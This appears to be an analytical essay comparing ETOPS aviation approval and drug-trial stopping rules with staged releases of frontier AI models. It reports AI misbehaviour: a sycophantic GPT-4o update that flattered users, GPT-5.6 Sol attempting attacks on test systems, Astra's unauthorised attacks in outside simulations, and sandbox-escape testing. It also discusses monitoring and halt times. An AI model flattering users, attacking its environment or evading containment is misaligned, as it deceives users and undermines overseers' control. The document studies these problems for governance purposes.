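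| Limit | First available | Target for engine shutdowns | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, Caribbean | None stated | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific only | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | Existing approval for 180 minutes |
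| 330 minutes | 2011, Boeing 777 | 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12 months at 240 minutes |

A simplified calculation shows how strict these targets are. Let *r* be an engine's hourly shutdown rate and *T* the number of hours to the nearest airport. The chance that one engine shuts down during a flight of a given length is proportional to *r*, and the chance that the other then does so before landing is about *rT*, so the risk of losing both is proportional to *r*²*T*. Moving from 120 to 180 minutes makes *T* 1.5 times as large, but *r* has to fall from 0.05 to 0.02 per 1,000 hours. The tolerated risk of a double shutdown is therefore (0.02/0.05)² × 1.5 = 0.24, or about a quarter, of what it was before, even though the aircraft can fly further from an airport.

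As with backup systems, the calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. But contaminated fuel could stop both engines, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. ETOPS airlines therefore need special procedures for "dual maintenance", which means working on the same system on both engines.

Besides reliable engines, the aircraft needed at least three independent electrical generators and cargo fire suppression that would last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The FAA then looked at how that combination of aircraft and engine had performed in service, normally over at least 250,000 engine-hours. Two-engined aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need about 42 aircraft-years to reach that total.

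Even 250,000 hours give only a rough estimate of the shutdown rate. An engine that exactly met the 180-minute target would average five shutdowns in that period. A count of five would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours, mostly above the target. The FAA therefore also examined why each shutdown had happened and required fixes. An aircraft with a rate between the two targets could get 120 minutes if its maker showed that the fixes would bring the rate down to 0.02, and it became eligible for 180 minutes after a year.

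The airline needed separate permission because poor maintenance or planning could make a reliable aircraft unsafe. It had to train its crews, monitor its engines, and plan each flight around airports with suitable weather and rescue services. It normally also needed the experience shown in the table, although the FAA could shorten the period or accept equivalent experience. The FAA always required at least one validation flight.

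Permission also depends on performance after approval. Manufacturers normally report every month on engine shutdowns across the world fleet, including a 12-month average rate. If the rate rises above the target, the FAA asks what they are doing about it and can order repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval.

This system works partly because engine shutdowns are much more common than the accidents that regulators want to prevent. Most end with a safe landing on the remaining engine, but regulators could use dozens of them to estimate how likely a double failure is, without waiting for a crash. For Model H, a similar measure might be how often a user has to interrupt the model to prevent damage. These interruptions would be harder to count reliably than engine shutdowns, which pilots always notice, because a user may not notice what Model H has done wrong.

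Operators worldwide flew fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit for better reliability. They probably helped by giving manufacturers a commercial reason to fix the causes of shutdowns. But engines might have improved considerably anyway, and there was no control group.

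### The Boeing 777's shortcut

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly its new 777 on long ocean routes from the start, but the normal process required service experience first. An aircraft needed 250,000 engine-hours to qualify for 120 minutes and then another year to qualify for 180 (FAA, 2003). The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) gave the 777 a way to qualify without that record.

Boeing had to replace in-service experience with other evidence. Under this approach, called "early ETOPS", a manufacturer must show that its new design avoids the flaws that caused shutdowns and diversions in earlier aircraft. It must then test the aircraft and engines extensively, check the maintenance procedures, and fix significant problems before certification. The proposed revision in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) includes a test that runs one engine of each type through the equivalent of 3,000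 flights.

The 777 first flew in June 1994 and received its type certificate on 19 April 1995, according to CAA New Zealand's *Boeing 777*. On 30 May, after a validation programme of 1,000 flight cycles, the FAA approved it with Pratt & Whitney engines for routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. United Airlines began commercial flights eight days later. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the European authorities would allow only 120 minutes. Regulators could evidently disagree about how much testing should count in place of experience.

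Under the current rules, a manufacturer that uses early ETOPS must still run a system for reporting and resolving problems throughout the fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours. For a twin, the system must stay in place until the engine shutdown rate meets the target and the FAA considers it stable. Under the older route, regulators used service experience to decide whether to grant permission. With early ETOPS, they grant permission first and use that experience to check their decision, so passengers bear more risk if the tests have missed something.

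Manufacturers can still choose the older route, for which the FAA's *Appendix K* keeps the normal minimum of 250,000 engine-hours, or combine service experience with extra testing. The FAA therefore did not conclude from the 777 that service experience was unnecessary. The 777's engineers had decades of earlier jet failures to learn from and knew which ones the new design had to avoid. A developer would find it harder to follow the 777's route with an AI model whose most worrying failures have never happened before.

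In 2007, the FAA extended many ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. It did so because fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure can force any aircraft to land, however many engines it has. Boeing found that 33 of 73 cabin pressure failures at cruising altitude between 1980 and 2000 occurred on aircraft with more than two engines. Operators of these aircraft objected that 35 years of experience had shown the rules to be unnecessary. The FAA replied that these aircraft were now flying over more remote areas and some diversion airports had closed, so their past record did not fully apply to the new routes.

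### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning systems are even harder to certify than other software. Engineers train them on examples instead of writing every rule, so they cannot easily trace each action to a written requirement. The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), are adapting their existing principles to this technology.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024), a report for a European air traffic research programme, describes six levels. The machine gathers and analyses information at every level, but the human role shrinks as the level rises.

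| EASA level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supplies information | Makes and carries out every decision |
| 1B | Sets out feasible options | Chooses between them |
| 2A | Proposes a solution | Evaluates and refines it |
| 2B | Performs the tasks it receives | Decides which tasks to hand over |
| 3A | Acts on its own within set boundaries | Supervises on request, or when the system leaves those boundaries |
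| 3B | Acts on its own | Does not supervise |

Model H could move through similar levels, first suggesting commands, then running those the user approves, and finally working unattended. However, the scale only classifies systems. Unlike the ETOPS targets for longer routes, it does not set an error rate at which a system would be given more authority.

The FAA prefers to start with narrow uses and build on them. Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA and now works for Northrop Grumman, discussed this approach at a business aviation conference (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). He said the agency wants companies to help teach it through "incremental certification". Each concrete example would help the FAA decide how to handle the next, so it would not have to foresee every use at the outset.

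Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, deliberately chose a modest task for its first certifiable machine-learning component. The component calculates the best cruising altitude, which aircraft systems could already do. Kyle Ford of Collins said the company worked with the FAA for more than a year, mainly to find out whether a learned component could get through certification, and concluded that it could. This is the company's own account, and "certifiable" is a weaker claim than "certified". The task was also a fairly safe place to start, because a poor recommendation would probably waste fuel before it endangered anyone.

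Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, has more ambitious plans but still limits where it uses machine learning. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby said its autonomous flying system relies on machine learning only to navigate without GPS, detect obstacles and recognise terrain. Conventional methods handle everything else. In one demonstration, an aircraft using the system stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway.

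Ford said that Collins trains its models on the ground and then freezes them, so the same input always produces the same output. This makes tests repeatable and prevents a model from changing after approval. A frozen model can still be wrong, however, and it will repeat a mistake whenever it gets the same input. Aircraft cameras also rarely record exactly the same scene twice, so the company needs evidence of how the model handles inputs it never tested. Durand said that developers have to prove that their training data represent the weather, lighting and other conditions the aircraft will meet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers must also identify the conditions in which a model becomes less reliable and show that the drop in reliability does not create an unacceptable risk.

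Redundancy gives less protection here than it does against worn parts. If a neural network fails to detect an obstacle, a second copy given the same image will fail too. Durand's solution is to surround the model with other hardware and software that can detect a fault, warn the pilot and switch to a safe mode. This should work well if a simpler system can recognise a bad answer, such as an impossible cruising altitude. A missed obstacle is harder to catch, because the checking system would need another way to detect it.

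Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, argued that certification will fall behind if regulators insist on purely physical tests, delaying safety improvements. He wants them to accept more evidence from simulations. Simulations can cover far more situations than flight tests, including ones too dangerous to fly, but as with training data, there is a question of how well they represent real conditions.

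Both authorities are still developing their guidance, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, which expects companies to seek approval first for narrow uses that can be tested thoroughly. At the 2025 conference, speakers were still waiting for EASA's guidance on Level 3, where systems begin to act on their own. Durand would like developers to be able to retrain approved models periodically without full recertification, but he said that regulators and the industry still need to work out how to approve these updates.

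## How are frontier AI models released in stages today?

AI developers also widen access in steps, but no authority sets those steps the way the FAA does for long ocean routes. Each company mostly decides for itself who gets a model first, how long that stage lasts and what would justify the next one.

### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had already built all four sizes of the model but published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters in May, August and November, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

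Each version was two to three times as large as the last. Anyone could download it, so OpenAI was limiting how capable a model people had, rather than how many people had one. Once people had copies, OpenAI could not take that version back and could only withhold the next one.

OpenAI used the nine months partly to let outsiders study the larger models early. Researchers at Cornell University tested how easily machine-written text deceives people, and a group at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. Researchers at two other universities studied its biases and whether software could detect its output. In May, OpenAI also published sample text from all four sizes of the model, so researchers could start building detectors for versions the public did not yet have.

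Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. The Cornell work also suggested that each increase in model size added less to the model's ability to fool readers.

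This evidence was useful, but it came from the places where misuse was easiest to see. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not usually discuss their plans on public forums. A lack of misuse at one model size is also limited evidence about the next, since criminals may ignore a model because it writes too badly to be worth using.

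In August 2019, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version of GPT-2 "in a few months", so release was the default, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. By November, other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 protected the public less than it had in February. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

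Reactions were mixed. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged the release of its own language model, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the purpose was to practice. He expected AI researchers to face much harder release decisions later, and they had few past cases to learn from.

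### Three releases in 2026

By 2026, the leading American developers mostly ran their best models on their own servers. This let them choose individual customers, switch off particular functions and cut off access.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a select group of technology companies because the model could find, and potentially exploit, flaws in software, according to MeriTalk. The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, worked with Anthropic on testing it before any wider release. Kevin Hassett, the White House adviser who likened such vetting to drug approval, wanted models "proven safe" before release. But the White House was still considering an order to create a vetting process, so nobody had settled what standard Mythos had to meet. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead over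 its rivals, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of Anthropic.

The online post *Proposal* recommends restricted release, as in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos, as a standard first step. Its main evidence is that Glasswing gave the public advance notice of a sharp rise in what AI could do in cybersecurity.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview in late June, at the US government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He expected the preview to last a couple of weeks, and OpenAI released the model to the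 public in July. OpenAI complied with the request but argued that this process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI first had to decide whether its own staff could safely work with GPT-6 Astra. Internal tests suggested that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and on 7 August the company paused internal work on it until stricter security controls were in place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 3 September, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

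The "Critical" level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published policy on severe risks. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the lower level, "High", until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. It then makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

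| Model | Who had access, in order | Time before wider release | Evidence sought | Who decided to widen access | Was there a published criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Everyone, one size at a time; a few research partners saw larger sizes early | Nine months over four sizes | Misuse, bias, how well people and software detect its text | OpenAI | No threshold, but OpenAI named two things that could change its plan |
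| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected technology companies | About four months | Whether it could harm businesses or government through software flaws | Anthropic, while working with the National Cyber Director | No agreed standard for "proven safe" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Partners known to the government, then the public | A few weeks | Results of further testing and a government security review | OpenAI, with the government reportedly approving early customers | Not for ending the preview |
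| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI staff, selected organisations, then paying customers; full cyber functions only for a small group | Days between the first organisations and paying customers | Level of cyber capability, strength of security controls | OpenAI | Partly: OpenAI had published the capability levels but no measure of "sufficient" safeguards |

OpenAI's published levels determine when a model needs stronger protection, but not what must happen among the first hundred customers before the next ten thousand get access. The second question is closer to what a drug company has to work out between trial phases.

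The choice of first users also limits what a company can learn from them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that the first users cover a wider range of purposes. Auditors would also have less reason to fear that publishing unflattering results would lose them access. The US government played a similar role in the GPT-5.6 preview by having a say over the customers, but its concern was security. Trusted partners can find many faults in a model, but their use of it reveals little about what people who would not have been trusted with early access will do with it.

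### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more general system that starts well before a model has customers. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model moves from one to the next.

The first stage is research, when OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. The company does not yet know whether the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and limits what they can reach on its own network. To test these barriers, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape them.

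In the second stage, internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. The model may have access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and other internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account. A sandbox can't contain a model whose work requires this access, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and monitors every internal use that involves tools.

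The third stage is external deployment, when customers get access. At each review, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and the board committee may oversee them, but OpenAI does not say that either always happens.

This resembles the sequence from laboratory to trial to market, and OpenAI has set a check before internal use as well as before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had argued for such earlier checks. It pointed out that staff could misuse a model, that the model could itself cause harm inside the company, and that thieves could steal it even if nobody was using it. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent these harms.

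The number of people using the model grows at each of the three stages, but its permissions may increase most at the second, when it gains access to the company's private systems. This is like giving the highest dose in a drug trial to the laboratory's staff.

Strict rules for public release can make this imbalance worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding a model back from the public without also delaying its development and internal use. Its examples include Mythos and US export controls that delayed another Anthropic model, Claude Fable. Such a delay stops customers from misusing the model, which may be a large benefit. But the company can keep using the model to build a stronger one, and outsiders have less chance to learn what it can do.

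### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model internally for research on making future models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Staff may still use it for work on alignment, security and safety.

Amodei announced the rule on 30 November 2026. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he does not think AI can yet build its successor without human involvement, but believes it may soon be able to.

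How much a wait slows research depends on how much faster the new model is to work with than the old one. Suppose researchers get as much done in one day with the old model as in *a* days without a model, and would get *b* days' worth done with the new one. If they use the old model during a wait of *T* days, they fall behind by *T*(*b* − *a*) days' worth of unaided work. This sets them back by *T*(1 − *a*/*b*) days, the time they would need to do that work with the new model.

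If the old model makes them twice as fast as they are unaided and the new one would make them 2.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays their work by only about three days. If the new model would make them ten times as fast, the same wait delays their work by 11 days. The rule therefore has little effect on ordinary progress but a larger effect on a sudden acceleration. In the extreme case, where each model could build the next almost at once, a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow up to four.

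Amodei wants the law to require the longer kind of wait. He proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would again be exempt, and that Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

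The 30-day wait before a first human drug trial in the US starts when the FDA receives the drug company's evidence, and FDA staff use that time to look for reasons to block the trial. Anthropic's 14-day period starts when training ends, regardless of the evidence at that point, and no regulator has to receive anything. Anthropic's rule also covers only one use of the model, whereas the FDA's covers every human dose.

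Both waits end in permission by default. The FDA's wait is still useful because someone with the power to object spends it reading the evidence. Amodei's legal proposal is closer to the FDA's wait than Anthropic's current rule is, because an agency could prolong the wait.

Fourteen days is also short compared with how long testing takes. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen quotes an EU code of practice that describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the severe risks it covers, which is twice as long as Anthropic's wait. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had access to it for four weeks and spent three of them evaluating it. Testers can start on earlier versions before training finishes, so they may get more than 14 days. But if the wait ends before the tests do, the developer can't use their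 results before going ahead. The ten-minute gaps between volunteers in the TGN1412 trial had the same flaw.

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to the 14 days, and that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capability research. That line is blurry, since a better method for finding a model's mistakes, for instance, could make the model both safer and more useful to the team building the next one. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and practices from the inside in the autumn, so it might be able to check at least the dates.

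### What is the AI equivalent of a dose?

AI developers can limit exposure to a model in several ways, but they have no common unit for measuring these limits. By contrast, a doctor can double a dose of a drug, and a regulator can extend an airliner's diversion time limit from 120 to 180 minutes.

| What the developer can limit | Less exposure | More exposure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | A few partners | The general public | GPT-5.6 Sol |
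| Capability | A smaller version | The full version | GPT-2 |
| Tools | No live internet | Internet, company messages and code | OpenAI's research and internal stages |
| Autonomy | The model suggests, a person acts | The model acts unattended | EASA's levels for aircraft systems |
| Length of a run | Minutes | Days | OpenAI's model for long tasks |
| Safeguards removed | Refuses advanced hacking requests | Carries them out for approved testers | GPT-6 Astra |

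The post *Staged release* suggests two more limits on a new model's first users. A company could withhold fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further for their own purposes. It could also withhold powerful "scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it plan and carry out long tasks, though this is hard to enforce because customers usually build their own.

These limits interact, so a company cannot simply add up their effects. Internet access may be fairly harmless if Model H can only suggest web pages to a user. It is much riskier if the model can also read the user's files and work overnight, because it could then send those files to a stranger before anyone woke up. Tests that found internet access and overnight work safe separately would not show that they were safe together. Six limits with just two settings each already give 2⁶, or 64, combinations.

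The closest equivalent to the limit for twin-engined aircraft might be how long a model can act before someone can stop it. That depends on monitoring as well as on the length of the task. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI designed its system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and IT之家 adds that the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so most of the delay would come before the order. A company could reasonably let a model run for longer if the company had shown that it noticed trouble sooner, much as airlines won longer routes with more reliable engines. But a model can do a great deal in half an hour, and some actions, such as publishing a stolen password, can't be undone.

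Drug developers usually start by giving low doses to a few people, whereas AI developers often give the most powerful version to the fewest people. OpenAI reserves Astra's full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and its employees may give a model access that no customer would give it.

This makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse the model, because the company can choose people it trusts. But a trustworthy engineer offers little protection against a model doing something harmful that nobody asked for, particularly if the model can change the systems the engineer works on.

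### Evidence or the calendar?

A release depends on evidence only if some result could delay it. OpenAI said in advance what kinds of result could delay GPT-2's release, but not how much misuse would be too much. No such result appeared, and the release went ahead on schedule. That would be expected if the model was causing no serious problems, but also if OpenAI had already decided to release it whatever the evidence showed.

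GPT-5.6 Sol's preview looks more like a delay during which the release could still be blocked. Altman reportedly made public release conditional on the preview going well, but he already expected it to take a couple of weeks, and OpenAI had published prices for the full release on the first day. Partners or officials might have found something bad enough to change the plan, but outsiders didn't know what kind of finding would have done so.

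Paying customers were due to get access to Astra within days of the first organisations. That is enough time to notice repeated crashes, but hardly enough to discover a subtle form of misuse, investigate it, and test a fix. The wider group's access must therefore have depended almost entirely on what OpenAI knew before the first organisation logged in.

Evidence seems to have mattered more inside OpenAI. The company tied the return of internal Astra work to stricter security controls rather than a date. It has also held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has kept some newer models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. These decisions show that a developer can hold back a model even when doing so hurts the developer, but they concern tests and safeguards. In a drug trial, the results from one group of patients help determine whether the next group gets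 the drug. None of the three releases in 2026 offers a clear public example of results from one group of users helping to determine whether the next group got access.

### Are the steps too small to need stages?

*Staged release* gives reasons to doubt that releasing models gradually matters much. Most new models improve only slightly on the models people already have, so there is little reason to split their release into stages. If a developer has also tested the model well, left a margin for error and set up good defences against misuse, a gradual release adds almost nothing.

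The post said this argument depended on models not yet having shown warning signs of dangerous capabilities, and predicted that staged release would become more important once small advances could enable a catastrophe. OpenAI's tests have since suggested that Astra may reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The post also questioned whether any company was doing everything else very well, and a company that is bad at testing has more to gain from starting with a small release.

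Small improvements can also have large effects. Suppose an attack on a computer network has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). If the next model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 35% of attempts. The attacker would succeed about three times as often, even though a test of individual steps would show only a modest improvement.

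The size of a step can also differ between a company's staff and its customers. Anthropic's staff may see a series of models, each only a little better than the last. If the company keeps several of those models to itself and then releases the latest, its customers get all the improvements at once.

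## When does a trial stop, and what would make an AI release stop?

Researchers usually check the results of a large drug trial several times before it ends, since patients may be dying of a side effect or missing out on a cure. Each check, called an interim analysis, is another opportunity to mistake a random result for a real effect, so researchers decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial.

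### The cost of looking early

Researchers conventionally call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing and they test once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. Five separate trials would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for five tests within one trial because each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

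The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks stays at 5%. Statisticians often measure evidence by *z*, the observed difference divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a *z* of 1.96. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same limit, higher than 1.96, at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. With five looks, their limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

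| Look | Share of the data | Pocock limit (equivalent P value) | O'Brien-Fleming limit (equivalent P value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

Pocock's rule makes it much easier to stop early, but it sets a stricter threshold for the final analysis. A final P value of 0.03 would count as a success in a trial with no interim looks but as a failure under Pocock. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the team must also plan for about 21% more patients than it would without interim looks, compared with about 3% more under O'Brien-Fleming.

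Both rules require the team to know in advance how many looks there will be and when. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed that requirement in 1983 by having the team choose a formula for how much of the 5% it may have used by the time it has a share *t* of the planned data. One formula that behaves like Pocock's rule is 0.05 × ln(1 + 1.718*t*), which allows the team to use 3.1 of the 5 percentage points by halfway through the trial. The version that behaves like O'Brien-Fleming allows only 0.6. The team can add or move a look, as long as it doesn't do so because of what the results seem to show.

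An AI developer that checks complaints and error rates every day reviews its data far more often than any trial committee. Without a stopping rule, it will see many false alarms, and its staff may learn to ignore alarms and miss a real problem.

### Benefit, harm and futility

Researchers may stop a trial early because the drug clearly works, is hurting people, or has little chance of showing a benefit. They usually want the strongest evidence before stopping for benefit. Spectacular early results tend to exaggerate the effect, since a team that stops when the results look best is partly selecting for luck. Stopping also ends the best opportunity to find side effects that take longer to appear.

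A committee can justify stopping a trial for harm without being nearly certain that the drug is harmful. If it stops the trial wrongly, patients may lose a useful drug, but if it waits for near certainty, people in the trial may die in the meantime.

The decision to stop a trial for futility depends on a forecast of how it will end. Suppose a trial began with a 90% chance of detecting the benefit its designers hoped for, and halfway through both groups are doing equally well. If that benefit is real, the trial still has about a 32% chance of ending with a significant result in the drug's favour, compared with about 0.3% if the drug does nothing. The committee therefore has to decide how likely it still thinks the hoped-for benefit is.

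### How ILLUMINATE ended

Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. People with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer hoped that raising it would prevent them. Its large trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a random half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year, patients on torcetrapib had about 72% more HDL than at the start and about 25% less LDL, the harmful kind.

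Meanwhile, an independent committee was comparing deaths in the trial's two groups. Its threshold for stopping the trial was a P value below 0.01 for death from any cause. When it recommended stopping, 82 patients had died in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other. Pfizer ended the trial on 2 December 2006.

A rough calculation shows that these deaths crossed the boundary. If torcetrapib made no difference, each of the 133 deaths was equally likely to fall in either group, so we would expect 66.5 in each, with a standard deviation of √133/2, or about 5.8. The 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group were 2.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which gives a P value of about 0.007. The final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it, and patients on torcetrapib also had 25% more major cardiovascular events.

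When the trial stopped, the excess was about four deaths per thousand patients. No doctor treating a few dozen of them could have noticed it, and the cholesterol results would have encouraged everyone to continue. The committee detected the excess because it had a control group, a count of deaths, and a limit it had set before anyone knew which group would have more deaths.

### An update that users liked

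In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's standard tests. It had also seemed popular in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

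An A/B test is a randomised trial, so OpenAI had a control group, but it didn't measure the right outcome. Like HDL in ILLUMINATE, users' approval was quick to measure and normally accompanied something good, but it improved while the product got worse. Approval was an especially poor measure here because people tend to like flattery and OpenAI had partly trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

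The quick withdrawal limited the damage, but no numerical threshold set in advance triggered it. OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Such a rule can be useful without a numerical threshold, as long as someone other than the launch team decides when a tester's concern has been resolved.

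### Capability thresholds

AI companies' published stopping rules mostly concern what a model can do, and they apply before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine have conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight have conditions for halting development. Most of the policies describe their thresholds in words. Microsoft says it needs this flexibility because understanding of the risks is still evolving. xAI gives quantitative thresholds but says it "may utilize" them, so they don't necessarily bind the company.

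OpenAI's High level covers capabilities that would make existing routes to severe harm much easier. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The Critical level covers new kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Careful people could disagree about how many systems count as "many". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. More than three weeks passed before OpenAI said that the model had reached Critical.

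OpenAI can release even a model at that level once it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence for that judgement. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. A pass mark is hard to choose because even a low failure rate can let a persistent attacker through. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals.

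OpenAI also ran tests designed to give its models a chance to attack the systems around the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, the UK AI Security Institute ran its own simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A company that chooses both the tests and the pass mark can reach a different conclusion from an outsider even if both are honest.

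OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions do constrain the company, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them. In a drug trial, a competitor's reckless conduct would not justify accepting more deaths.

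The law now makes some of these promises harder to ignore. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as METR's comparison notes, but lets them set the thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the company's legal duties. OpenAI can presumably change those practices more freely.

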